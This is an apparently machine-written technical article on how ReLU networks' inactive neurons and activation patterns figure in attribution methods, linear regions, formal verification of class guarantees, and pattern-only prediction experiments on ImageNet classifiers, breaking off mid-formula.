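# Inactive Neurons in Explanations of Neural Network Predictions

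## Active neurons, inactive neurons and what an explanation assigns

An artificial neural network computes an output, such as a score for the label "cat", from an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each step is ordinary arithmetic, but a large network takes so many steps that nobody can tell from them why it gave one answer and not another. Methods for explaining predictions try to show why, usually by giving each pixel or neuron a number that represents its share in the result.

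In many networks, most neurons output exactly zero for any given input. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should assign these inactive neurons any credit for the output. The obvious reason to leave them out is that they pass nothing on to the next layer. However, the set of inactive neurons differs from one input to the next, and the output depends on which neurons are in it.

### What a neuron computes

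A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds up the products and one more number, the bias. The total is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies an activation function to this total and passes on the result, its post-activation. Without activation functions, a stack of layers could compute only weighted sums of its inputs, plus constants. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed while the input changes.

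The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the activation function that produces exact zeros. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) write z for the pre-activation and χ for the post-activation of a hidden neuron (one between the input and the output), so that χ = max(0, z). In *Switched Linear Projections and Inactive State Sensitivity for Deep Neural Network Interpretability*, Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2019) use "activity" for the pre-activation, so a neuron that is inactive in their sense can have a large negative activity.

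A network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden neurons, h1 and h2, is small enough to work out by hand:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3)
- s = 2·h1 − h2 − 1

The network assigns the input to class A if the score s is positive and to class B otherwise. The neuron h1 has weights 1 and −1 and a bias of 0; h2 has weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −3. The score is itself a weighted sum with a bias of −1, but no ReLU follows it, so it can be negative. For the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, written (1, 0), the values are:

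| Neuron | Pre-activation | Post-activation | State | Term in s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 | on | 2 · 1 = 2 |
| h2 | 1 + 0 − 3 = −2 | 0 | off | −1 · 0 = 0 |

Adding the bias of −1 gives s = 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, and the network chooses class A.

The ReLU turns h2's pre-activation of −2 into zero. It would have done the same to −0.1 or −200, and the score would have been the same. The size of the negative value still matters if the input changes because, as Szymanski and colleagues point out, the further a neuron's pre-activation lies below zero, the less likely the neuron is to switch on.

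A neuron is active for an input if its post-activation is above zero, and inactive if its post-activation is zero. When the pre-activation is exactly zero, Sudjianto and colleagues count the neuron as active in their definition but inactive in their worked example. The definition used here counts it as inactive. The choice doesn't affect the network's output, since the neuron passes on zero either way.

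A dead neuron is one that is inactive for every input. The neuron h2 is inactive at (1, 0) but not dead, because at (3, 1) its pre-activation is 3 + 1 − 3 = 1, which makes it active. Whether a neuron is dead depends on which inputs the network can receive. If x1 and x2 always lay between 0 and 1, their sum could never exceed 2, so h2 would be dead. Szymanski and colleagues describe inactive neurons as "temporarily dead", meaning that removing them does not change the output for one particular input.

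The activation pattern lists which hidden neurons are on and which are off for one input. Sudjianto and colleagues define it as a string of ones and zeros, one per hidden neuron. In the example network, the pattern is "on, off" at (1, 0) and "on, on" at (3, 1). The pattern leaves out magnitudes, so a neuron that outputs 0.01 and a neuron that outputs 100 both count as on.

### How common inactivity is

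Szymanski and colleagues counted active neurons in a small image classifier with two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image, and one further hidden layer of 512 neurons. Counting each filter once per position, the version for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had 38,144 neurons. On average, 17% of them were active for a given digit. The share was 19% for a version trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and 20% for one trained on pictures of toys. When random noise surrounded the digits, the share in the MNIST network rose to between 23% and 27%. Some neurons counted as inactive may have had a positive output, because the definition also classes a neuron as inactive if its output is discarded by max pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value from a small group.

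Some larger image networks have a smaller share of inactive neurons. Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2019), in *Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability*, a later version of the same paper, report that on average 48% of the neurons in VGG16, a widely used image classifier, were inactive on ImageNet photographs, compared with more than 80% in their small network. *Sparse Convolutional Recurrent Learning for Efficient Event-based Neuromorphic Object Detection* (2025) gives a typical range of 20% to 50% zeros for standard residual blocks, the building units of another common family of image networks.

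Recent language models that use ReLU lie at the other end. The relevant neurons are in their feed-forward layers, which process each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 such neurons per layer. Without a penalty on activations, an average of 911 neurons per layer, or 16%, were active for a token. When they added a mild penalty on the size of the activations during training, fewer than 30 per layer were active on average. Mean accuracy on seven tasks was then 46.2%, against 46.4% for a conventional model of the same size. The number of active neurons also varied greatly with the token. Fragments of web addresses, after which the next token is easy to guess, activated the fewest neurons, and words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde"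 activated the most.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BitSparse*, measured a larger model, the eight-billion-parameter Nemotron-H, over about a million tokens of text. On average, 92.73% of its feed-forward activations were exactly zero, and the layers they list ranged from 86% to 97%. Nemotron-H squares the output of the ReLU, which can round some very small positive values down to zero, so the true share of inactive neurons may be a little lower. Zhu and colleagues also tracked the share of zeros in a much smaller model during training. It began at about 50%, roughly as expected from random weights, whose sums are as likely to be negative as positive. It then climbed quickly to 82%, although the training objective did not reward zeros.

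None of these percentages holds for language models in general, because many such models use smoother activation functions that rarely give an exact zero. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) notes that methods built on exact zeros do not apply directly to these models.

Dead neurons should be counted separately, because a dead neuron has the same entry in every activation pattern and so carries no information about the input. If most inactive neurons were dead, the pattern would hardly vary. The survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) treats dying neurons as a known weakness of ReLU, since a dead neuron no longer contributes to learning. The share of dead neurons varies widely between models and layers. *Aurora* (2026), a paper on a training algorithm, looked for dead neurons in Rnj-1,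 a language model with 8.3 billion parameters. Many neurons in the early layers were dead, but beyond the tenth layer the share stayed below 0.1%. In another recent model, Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the neurons in the first layer were dead. These figures depend on thresholds the researchers chose for their own experiments and on a handful of data sets, since nobody can test a network on every possible input. The choice of data set seems to have made little difference, because almost every neuron in Rnj-1 that was dead on one data set was also dead on the others.

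A network that ends training with many dead neurons does not necessarily work badly. This holds for the learning agents studied in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), in which the first part of the network keeps its random initial weights and only the later layers learn.

### What an attribution method does

An attribution method takes a network, an input and the network's prediction, and returns a number for each part of the input. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) defines an attribution for a network that computes a function F on an input x = (x1, …, xn) as a list (a1, …, an), where ai is the contribution of xi to F(x). For an image classifier, the xi are pixels, and the attribution is usually drawn as a heatmap over the image. Many papers call these contributions relevance.

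Credit for a score only makes sense relative to another score. Many methods therefore require a second input, called the reference or baseline, which should contain nothing of interest. For images, a common choice is an all-black picture. The method then explains the difference between the two scores. In the example network, the reference can be (0, 0), where both hidden neurons are off, with pre-activations of 0 and −3, and s = −1. The score at (1, 0) is 1, so the method has a difference of 2 to divide up.

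The same idea extends from inputs to hidden neurons. Dhamdhere and colleagues define conductance, which measures how much of the credit assigned to the inputs flows through a given neuron. The conductances of all the neurons in one hidden layer add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the predictions for the input x and the reference x′. Not every method has this property. When a method does, any credit it gives an inactive neuron must come from the other neurons in the same layer, because the total is fixed.

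A neuron's relevance differs from its output and can be negative. A ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, but Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that it can still lower the prediction, depending on its outgoing weights. For example, h2 enters s with a weight of −1, so it counts against class A whenever it is active.

One way to check relevance scores is ablation, which means replacing a neuron's value with a fixed one and observing the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues switched off filters in an image classifier one after another, starting with those of highest conductance. On average, switching off 3.7 of the 5,484 filters was enough to change the predicted label. At (1, 0), setting h1 to zero lowers s from 1 to −1 and changes the class to B. Setting h2 to zero changes nothing because it is already zero. Setting neurons to zero therefore cannot show whether an inactive neuron matters.

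### Does the pattern carry the prediction, and does h2 deserve credit?

Suppose we record the pattern "on, off" at (1, 0) and discard the input and all the values. We can still infer that x1 was greater than x2, because h1 is on, and that x1 + x2 was at most 3, because h2 is off. In a large network, researchers can measure by experiment how much of the prediction can be recovered from the pattern. Han, Kim and Kwak (2024), in *Respect the model*, found that image classifiers keep much of their accuracy when they receive an empty image together with the pattern recorded from the real one.

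Most standard methods give h2 no relevance for class A because its term in the score is 0. One argument for giving it some credit is that, with h1 unchanged, an output of 1 or more from h2 would have changed the prediction to class B, so the prediction depended on h2 staying below 1. Szymanski and colleagues argue along these lines that something in the input switches neurons off and so regulates what the active neurons compute. One can reply that the term of 0 fully records what h2 added, and that a network can have thousands of inactive neurons, not all of which belong in an explanation.

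Anyone who gives h2 credit must also decide where that credit goes next, since the aim is usually to trace it back to the input. The pre-activation of h2 is −2, the sum of 1 from x1, 0 from x2 and −3 from the bias. The input x1 therefore pushed h2 towards switching on, and the bias kept it off. The bias is the same for every input and doesn't correspond to any part of it, such as a pixel in an image.

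Han and colleagues take the accuracy that remains when only the pattern of active and inactive neurons is used as a sign that inactive neurons are important. They conclude that relevance should include the contributions that earlier neurons make to inactive ones. That step needs a separate argument. The prediction could depend on the pattern as a whole, which would not settle how much of the credit, if any, belongs to h2.

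## What an activation pattern fixes mathematically

The activation pattern of a ReLU network fixes the formula that computes the output from the input. Two inputs with the same pattern can still be classified differently, because the same formula can give different outputs for different inputs. Some patterns do guarantee the same class for every input that produces them, and researchers have proved such guarantees for small trained networks.

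### One affine function per pattern

A ReLU multiplies a neuron's pre-activation by 1 if the neuron is on and by 0 if it is off. If we know the pattern in advance, we can replace every ReLU with multiplication by a constant. In the example network, where h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3) and s = 2·h1 − h2 − 1, the pattern "on, off" makes h1 equal to x1 − x2 and h2 equal to 0, so:

s = 2·(x1 − x2) − 0 − 1 = 2x1 − 2x2 − 1

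This is an affine function, which means that it multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds a constant. Here the weights are 2 and −2 and the constant is −1. The same substitution works for the other three patterns:

| h1 | h2 | Inputs with this pattern | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 3 | 2x1 − 2x2 − 1 |
| on | on | x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 > 3 | x1 − 3x2 + 2 |
| off | on | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 > 3 | −x1 − x2 + 2 |
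| off | off | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 3 | −1 |

The constant changes along with the weights. When h2 switches on, its bias of −3 is multiplied by its weight of −1 in the score, which raises the constant from −1 to 2.

Chaudhari and Moura (2025), in *ReLU Networks as Random Functions*, set out the general case with matrices. Let W1 and b1 be the weights and biases of a hidden layer, W2 and b2 those of the output layer, and z the activation pattern, written as a column of ones and zeros. The matrix diag[z] has these ones and zeros on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so multiplying by it keeps the values of the active neurons and erases the others. The output is then:

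f(x) = W2·diag[z]·(W1·x + b1) + b2

Multiplying out gives f(x) = W·x + b, where W = W2·diag[z]·W1 and b = W2·diag[z]·b1 + b2. Both W and b depend only on the trained weights and biases and on the activation pattern, not directly on x.

In a deeper network, the same step repeats at every layer. Suppose that the pre-activations of layer ℓ − 1 are an affine function of the input, Cℓ−1·x + dℓ−1. Masking them with that layer's part of the pattern, zℓ−1, and applying the next layer's weights and biases gives another affine function, with:

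- Cℓ = Wℓ·diag[zℓ−1]·Cℓ−1
- dℓ = Wℓ·diag[zℓ−1]·dℓ−1 + bℓ

The recursion starts from C1 = W1 and d1 = b1, and at the output layer it yields the W and b of the whole network. In the example, C1 has the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), and d1 is (0, −3). The pattern "on, off" sets the second row and the −3 to zero. The output layer, with weights 2 and −1, then gives W = (2, −2) and b = −1, as before.

Szymanski and colleagues proved the same result under the name "switched linear projection", since W and b switch to other values when a neuron changes state. Their theorem covers every neuron as well as the output. Even for an inactive neuron deep in the network, the pre-activation is an affine function of the input, with weights that depend on the states of the neurons before it.

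Szymanski and colleagues point out that W is the gradient of the neuron's pre-activation, or of the score, with respect to the input, which standard software computes automatically. The constant b is the pre-activation or score minus W·x. At (1, 0), the gradient of s is (2, −2), W·x is 2 and the score is 1, so b is −1. Szymanski and colleagues also apply this method to smoother activation functions, but there the gradient can change from one input to the next without any neuron crossing zero, so the on/off pattern no longer fixes W and b.

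### Convolution and max pooling

The same argument applies to convolutional layers. Szymanski and colleagues treat a convolutional layer as an ordinary layer in which most weights are zero and many of the others are equal. Its activation pattern has one entry for each filter at each position.

Max pooling is different because taking the largest of several numbers is not an affine operation. Suppose two active neurons with outputs of 2 and 5 feed into one pooling step. The step passes on 5, so the rest of the network uses the second neuron's affine function. For another input, the outputs might be 5 and 2, and the network would use the first neuron's function instead. Both neurons are on in both cases, so the on/off states alone do not determine W and b.

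Szymanski and colleagues avoid this problem because they also count a neuron as inactive when a pooling step does not select it, so their pattern fixes a single affine function. Under the definition used here, fixing the function requires both the pattern and a record of which neuron each pooling step selects.

The theorem also holds only if every remaining step of the network is affine. Attention layers in language models multiply activations by one another, so for these models the theorem applies to a single ReLU feed-forward layer but not to the whole network.

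### Linear regions

The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. In the example network, the lines x1 = x2 and x1 + x2 = 3 cut the plane into four regions. The score is continuous across these lines. For example, h2 has a pre-activation of zero where x1 + x2 = 3, so the formulas on either side give the same value there.

Once the states of all earlier neurons are given, a neuron's pre-activation is an affine function of the input. The neuron is on where this function is positive and off elsewhere, so a full pattern is a list of linear inequalities, one per neuron. The inputs that satisfy all of them form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

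A network with n neurons has at most 2^n patterns (*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, 2024). Some of these never occur because their inequalities contradict one another. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) draw the regions of a network with two inputs and four hidden neurons, which has 16 conceivable patterns but only 11 regions. According to Chaudhari and Moura, the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers, but trained networks have far fewer.

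Real inputs fall in only some of the regions, and Chaudhari and Moura developed a way to estimate which ones without running the network on any inputs. They describe the inputs by a probability distribution, in the simplest case a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions). The probability of a pattern is the probability that an input falls inside its polytope. For a network with 12 hidden neurons, which is small enough to check every pattern, the calculated probabilities closely matched those estimated from a million random inputs.

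For larger networks, they look only for the likely patterns. They calculate the probability that each neuron in the first layer is on. If it is far enough from one half, they fix the neuron in its more likely state; otherwise they consider both states. They then repeat this for the next layer with each remaining combination of states.

They tested this on an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. For each digit, they fitted a Gaussian to the training images, computed the set of likely patterns, and counted how many test images of that digit had a pattern in the set. The result depends heavily on how quickly they fix a neuron:

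| A neuron counts as undecided if its probability of being on is between | Test images whose pattern is in the set (lowest to highest digit) |
|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 1% to 16% |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 12% to 31% |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 34% to 70% |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 63% to 100% |

With the widest range, the sets for 0, 3, 5 and 7 contained the pattern of every test image. But each set can hold up to 2^30 patterns, or about a billion, even though Chaudhari and Moura limited the branching to ten neurons per layer. The low figures in the first row show that images of one digit do not share a few typical patterns, even in a network with only 48 hidden neurons. The test also does not show whether a pattern belongs to one digit only, since the same pattern could appear in the sets for both 3 and 8.

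### The same pattern with different classes

The inputs (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.2) both produce the pattern "on, off" in the example network, so the same formula applies to both:

- At (1, 0), s = 2·1 − 2·0 − 1 = 1, and the network chooses class A.
- At (0.4, 0.2), s = 2·0.4 − 2·0.2 − 1 = −0.6, and the network chooses class B.

The post-activation of h1 is 1 for the first input and 0.2 for the second, but the pattern records both as "on". Within this region, the boundary between the classes is the line x1 − x2 = 0.5, where no neuron switches on or off.

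The pattern fixes the score itself only if all the weights in W are zero, as in the region "off, off", where s is −1 for every input. Everywhere else in the example network, the score depends on both the pattern and the input. The theorem therefore does not imply that a classifier will stay accurate when it receives the pattern without the image, which only an experiment can show.

### When a pattern guarantees a class

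A pattern guarantees a class if the score stays on one side of the class boundary throughout the region. If h1 is off, then s = −h2 − 1, and since h2 is never negative, s is at most −1. A single inactive neuron, h1, is therefore sufficient for the network to predict class B, whether h2 is on or off. The condition "h1 is off" is a partial pattern, which fixes the states of some neurons and leaves the others open.

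It isn't a necessary condition, because (0.4, 0.2) falls in class B with h1 on. No on/off condition in this network is sufficient for class A. The pattern "on, off" contains inputs from both classes, and so does "on, on", where the score is 2 at (3, 1) and −1.7 at (2, 1.9). A sufficient condition for class A has to include the size of an activation, for example "h2 is off and h1 is above 0.5".

A guarantee is fairly easy to check for a full pattern, because the score is affine and the region is a polytope. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising affine functions under linear inequalities, can therefore find the lowest and highest scores in the region. Checking is harder for a partial pattern, because each neuron it doesn't fix could be on or off, so the number of combinations can double with each one.

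### Searching for guarantees in trained networks

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, searched trained networks for patterns of on/off conditions that guarantee a class. They wanted minimal patterns, which lose the guarantee if any neuron is dropped. More inputs satisfy a pattern when it has fewer conditions. Gopinath and colleagues call the number of inputs in a data set that satisfy a pattern its support.

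Their first method starts from one input and its full pattern. They use Reluplex, a program that checks properties of ReLU networks, to search for an input that follows the pattern but receives a different label. If Reluplex finds one, the pattern alone does not guarantee the label. If it proves that none exists, the guarantee holds for every input that follows the pattern, including images unlike any in the data set. The researchers then free all the neurons in the last hidden layer from the pattern and repeat the check, working backwards layer by layer until the guarantee fails. They restore the layer where it failed and try to free its neurons one by one.

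They applied this method to an MNIST classifier with ten layers of ten neurons. The best pattern for the digit 6 had only 11 conditions, covering the whole first layer and one neuron in the second, and 3,904 of the 60,000 training images satisfied it. Since about one image in ten shows a 6, that is roughly two thirds of the sixes. Most patterns held for far fewer images. Half of the 22 they list held for fewer than 20, and one pattern for the digit 5, with 52 conditions, held for a single image.

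A pattern that fixes every neuron up to some layer is likely to have a small support. Gopinath and colleagues point out that an input may share its full pattern with only a few others very close to it. A full pattern can thus guarantee a class simply because its region is tiny, and such a guarantee is little evidence of what the network has learned.

Their second method constrains neurons in one layer and leaves all earlier neurons unconstrained. Inputs that match such a pattern can come from many linear regions and need not look alike. To find candidate patterns, the researchers record which neurons in the layer are on for a large number of inputs, then train a decision tree to predict the network's output from these records. Each branching point in the tree tests whether a particular neuron is on, so each path through the tree is a partial pattern. They discard any pattern with exceptions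 in the data and check the rest with Reluplex. If Reluplex finds a counterexample, they add conditions on more neurons in the layer and try again.

They used this method on a network from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and chooses among five instructions, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". One pattern in the fifth layer predicted "clear of conflict" and had a support of 109,417 out of 384,221 inputs, or about 28%. Reluplex could not prove that the pattern always leads to this prediction. The proof succeeded within five minutes after they added two rounds of conditions, so the proven version covers at most 28% of the inputs. When the researchers used the pattern in a larger proof, they had to fix 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.

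They also split this pattern into full patterns of the first five layers. They proved 3,600 of these, which together covered 5,532 inputs, about 1.5 per pattern.

Such patterns can make other proofs faster. To show that every input within certain ranges of distance and speed leads to "clear of conflict", one can first prove that these inputs all follow a pattern and then that the pattern implies the instruction. One such proof took 7 minutes instead of 31. Reluplex had given no answer on another problem after 12 hours. Gopinath and colleagues split that problem into parallel checks based on patterns, and the longest took 2 hours and 10 minutes.

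In a larger MNIST network, they skipped the proofs and tested patterns on 5,000 images. When an image matched a pattern that had been at least 98% accurate in this test, they returned the pattern's label without computing the later layers. This reduced computation time by 22%, and accuracy fell from 99.43% to 99.03%. Patterns in a middle layer can therefore predict the output well for many images, even without a formal guarantee.

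### Patterns for a whole class

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022), Geng, Le and colleagues looked for a single activation pattern that covers most images of a digit. Earlier verification work had mostly tried to prove that a network's label stays the same when an image changes slightly. Such proofs cover only images very close to the original, and unseen images of the same digit usually lie further away.

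An activation pattern can include neurons from all hidden layers. One way to build a pattern is to run the network on all training images of one digit and choose a threshold, such as 99%. A neuron enters the pattern as "on" if it is active for at least 99% of the images, and as "off" if it is inactive for at least 99%. The pattern doesn't constrain the other neurons. Lowering the threshold adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer images satisfy it.

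For the digit 1, in a network with four layers of 256 neurons, the effect on the 1,135 test images was as follows:

| Threshold | Images of 1 that follow the pattern | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 | 8 |
| 99% | 959 | 0 |
| 95% | 456 | 0 |
| 90% | 126 | 0 |

Geng and colleagues checked the patterns with Marabou, another verification program. Marabou accepts a condition such as "this neuron is on" directly, as a requirement that the neuron's output equal its pre-activation and that the pre-activation not be negative. Each such condition removes one of the choices that make verification slow. With the 99% threshold, Marabou proved that every possible input that follows the pattern for the digit 1 is labeled 1. This pattern covers 84% of the test images of that digit. The pattern with the 100% threshold covers 99% of them, but some inputs that follow it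 receive another label, including some that are close to an ordinary image of a 1.

The 99% patterns for the other digits covered between 71% and 82% of their test images, but the proof that Geng and colleagues report for the whole input space is for the digit 1. They also proved, for all ten digits, that no input can follow the patterns of two digits at once. This is immediate in some cases, because one pattern requires a neuron to be on and the other requires the same neuron to be off.

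The results were weaker for colour photographs. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, no neuron had the same state for all training images of a class, so no pattern existed at the 100% threshold. Geng and colleagues therefore combined looser patterns with a limit on how far an input may lie from a given photograph, and tried to prove only that the label could not change to one particular other class. Even so, at the largest distance they tried, the proof succeeded for at most three of seven photographs.

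### How many conditions a guarantee needs

A pattern built from thresholds includes every neuron whose state is nearly constant for the class, whether or not the guarantee depends on it. The follow-up paper by Geng and colleagues removes the superfluous conditions. Their basic method goes through the neurons in turn, drops a neuron's condition and runs Marabou again. If the proof still succeeds, the condition stays out; if not, it goes back in. They applied it to the MNIST network with 1,024 hidden neurons and to a network with 128 hidden neurons that classifies breast tumours:

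| Class | Conditions before | Conditions after | Test images or cases covered before | Covered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 751 | 480 | 71.5% | 98.8% |
| Digit 1 | 745 | 491 | 70.1% | 98.6% |
| Digit 4 | 712 | 506 | 75.2% | 97.5% |
| Tumour class 0 | 102 | 31 | 81.4% | 95.4% |
| Tumour class 1 | 93 | 32 | 80.3% | 94.4% |

In the MNIST network, nearly half of all hidden neurons remain in the pattern. The guarantee depends on hundreds of neurons, whereas one was enough in the example network. Fewer may be enough here too, because Geng and colleagues kept a condition whenever Marabou did not finish within five minutes. A faster method, which drops many conditions at random in each round, needed 33 runs of Marabou for the digit 0 instead of 751. The resulting pattern had 532 conditions and covered 93% of the test images.

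There are two reasons for caution about the coverage figures. First, the starting pattern for the digit 1 covers 70% of the test images here but 84% in the earlier paper, although Geng and colleagues say both used the same method on the same network. Second, they present the goal as a guarantee for all inputs, but their definition of a verified pattern accepts guarantees that hold only near a given image. A coverage of 98% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a proof for the whole input space covers 98% of the images.

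A pattern is "minimal" here if the proof fails when any single condition is removed. A class can have several minimal patterns, and a neuron that is necessary in one may be absent from another. A neuron's presence in a minimal pattern therefore does not reliably show how important it is.

### Limits of the proofs

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turns the decision-tree method into a software tool and extends it to conditions on the size of activations. One example is a rule for the digit 2 in a small convolutional network. The rule fixes 15 of the 32 neurons in a layer near the output, requiring 7 to be active and 8 to be inactive.

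The rule was right for all 917 training images it applied to. On held-out images it was right about 95% of the time, and it covered 18% of the twos. Perfect agreement with the training data therefore does not prove a rule. Marabou proved only part of this one. It ruled out the digits 4 to 9 but timed out on 0, 1 and 3, and the whole process took 20 minutes. The result also holds only when every pixel and every neuron in the layer stays within the range found among the supporting images.

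A second rule, for the digit 5, limits the values in the network's last layer instead of using on/off states. It covered 78% of the held-out fives without an exception, and Marabou proved it in 15 seconds, again within a box. This does not show that values work better than on/off states in general, since the two rules concern different digits and different layers. Rules about a layer so close to the output are also easier to find and less informative. Gopinath and colleagues had already warned in their 2019 paper against choosing a layer too near the output.

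When a proof fails, the tool narrows the box and tries again, if necessary until the box contains one input. A proof for one input always succeeds, but it shows only what running the network on that input would show.

These proofs are not yet feasible for large networks. Geng and colleagues estimated patterns for the 8,192 neurons in the fully connected layers of VGG-19, a larger relative of VGG16, but could not verify them. Instead, they took images that followed their class's pattern and altered each one in 100 ways that made the network misclassify it. None of the altered images still followed the pattern. This is encouraging, but it covers only the alterations they tried.

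Gopinath and colleagues also used their tool to find rules that predict whether CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, classifies a photograph correctly. These rules set limits on activation values because the layer they chose does not apply a ReLU. The best rule for correct classifications was right for all the training images that satisfied it but only 67% of the test images that did. The accuracy of the best rule for errors fell from 100% to 36%. With 497 photographs and more than 263,000 activation values for each, a search could easily find rules that fit the training images by chance.

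## Predicting from the recorded pattern and an empty image

Proofs about activation patterns cover only small networks, and even there a pattern doesn't always determine the predicted class. For networks that sort photographs into a thousand categories, researchers have to measure how much of the prediction the pattern determines. Han and colleagues ran each network twice, first on a photograph to record the pattern and then on an empty image with that pattern imposed. They call the result Activation-Pattern-Only Prediction, or APOP.

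### The procedure

The photographs come from the validation set of ImageNet, which has 1,000 possible labels, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. For each photograph, the program goes through four steps:

1. The network processes the photograph as usual. At every ReLU, the program saves a mask with a 1 for each neuron whose output is positive and a 0 for each of the others. At every max-pooling step, it saves the position of the value that the step selects.
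2. The program replaces the photograph with an array of the same size that contains only zeros.
3. The network processes this array with the same weights and biases. In place of each ReLU, the program multiplies the pre-activations by the saved mask. In place of each max-pooling step, it takes the value at the saved position, even if that value is no longer the largest.
4. The program checks whether the class with the highest score is the correct label of the photograph.

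Unlike applying a ReLU, multiplying by the mask lets a neuron that was on for the photograph pass on a negative pre-activation. In the example network, where h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3), the pattern "on, on" makes h2 pass on −3 when the input is (0, 0). Han and colleagues therefore also ran a version that applies a ReLU on top of the mask. They tested both versions on inputs of all zeros, all ones, and Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1.

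### Results for eight image classifiers

Han and colleagues tested three VGG networks and five ResNets, a family whose building blocks add their input to their output. The number in each name is the number of layers with weights. The table gives the share of photographs for which the highest-scoring class was correct:

| Network | Photograph | Mask, zeros | Mask, ones | Mask, noise | Mask and ReLU, zeros |
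|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 67.9% | 54.5% | 49.0% | 25.1% | 66.0% |
| VGG16 | 69.8% | 57.5% | 52.7% | 29.0% | 68.5% |
| VGG19 | 70.5% | 59.4% | 54.6% | 29.6% | 69.5% |
| ResNet18 | 67.1% | 48.7% | 48.1% | 25.2% | 64.0% |
| ResNet34 | 71.1% | 55.8% | 51.0% | 31.9% | 69.2% |
| ResNet50 | 74.5% | 56.9% | 52.0% | 30.4% | 73.3% |
| ResNet101 | 75.6% | 56.0% | 51.5% | 32.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet152 | 77.0% | 61.2% | 55.9% | 35.6% | 75.9% |

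With zeros and no extra ReLU, the networks keep between 73% and 84% of their original accuracy. The right label has one of the five highest scores 73.4% to 82.6% of the time with zeros, compared with 87.7% to 93.6% with the photographs and 0.5% with guessing.

The weights, biases and array of zeros are the same for every photograph, so only the recorded masks and pooling positions can make the output differ between photographs. Without them, every photograph would receive the same label, and accuracy would be 0.1%. The recording therefore contains a great deal of information about the class, and the trained network can use much of it to predict the correct label.

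### The output for zeros is the constant term

Once the program has fixed the masks and pooling positions, the network follows the affine formula for linear regions, f(x) = W·x + b, where W and b depend on the recording. When x = 0, the output is b. APOP with zeros and no extra ReLU therefore measures how often the largest entry of b belongs to the correct class.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Instance-wise Linearization of Neural Network for Model Interpretation*, write out b for a network with n layers:

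b = W′n·…·W′2·b1 + W′n·…·W′3·b2 + … + W′n·bn−1 + bn

Here bi is the bias of layer i, and W′i is its weight matrix with the mask applied. Each layer's bias passes through all later layers, and the masks determine which paths it can take.

The two-neuron network shows that b does not always indicate the right class. Its score is s = 2·h1 − h2 − 1, where h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and it predicts class A when s is positive.

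| Input | Pattern | Score | Class | Formula for the pattern | Score for zeros | Class for zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | on, off | 1 | A | 2x1 − 2x2 − 1 | −1 | B |
| (3, 2) | on, on | −1 | B | x1 − 3x2 + 2 | 2 | A |

This method assigns the wrong class to both inputs. At (1, 0), the evidence for class A comes entirely from W·x, which is 2, and the empty image removes it. At (3, 2), the frozen pattern makes h2 pass on −3, and its weight of −1 in the score turns this into +3 for class A. The method's accuracy on ImageNet is therefore a finding about trained image classifiers and does not hold for every network.

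The test can go wrong in this way because it evaluates a formula that is valid in one region at a point where the network would normally use a different formula. The empty input (0, 0) has the pattern "off, off", so it lies outside both regions in the table.

So b depends on which picture the zeros stand for. Suppose we measure the two inputs from (2, 0) instead of (0, 0), and adjust the biases so the network still computes the same scores. An array of zeros then stands for the old input (2, 0). For the pattern "on, off", the score there is 2·2 − 0 − 1 = 3, so (1, 0) now gets the right class. For "on, on", it is 2 − 0 + 2 = 4, so (3, 2) is still wrong. The test result has changed even though the network and the patterns are the same. Programs for ImageNet classifiers usually subtract the average colour from every pixel before the network receives the image. If Han and colleagues did this,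 their empty image was a uniform grey, not black.

### Ones and noise

If the stand-in input is not all zeros, W·x no longer disappears. An array of ones adds the sum of each row of W to the corresponding class's score, which lowers accuracy by 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points compared with zeros.

Noise does more damage, and the formula suggests why. Let n be an array of noise, and consider the correct class c and some other class k. The difference between their scores is:

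(bc − bk) + (Wc − Wk)·n

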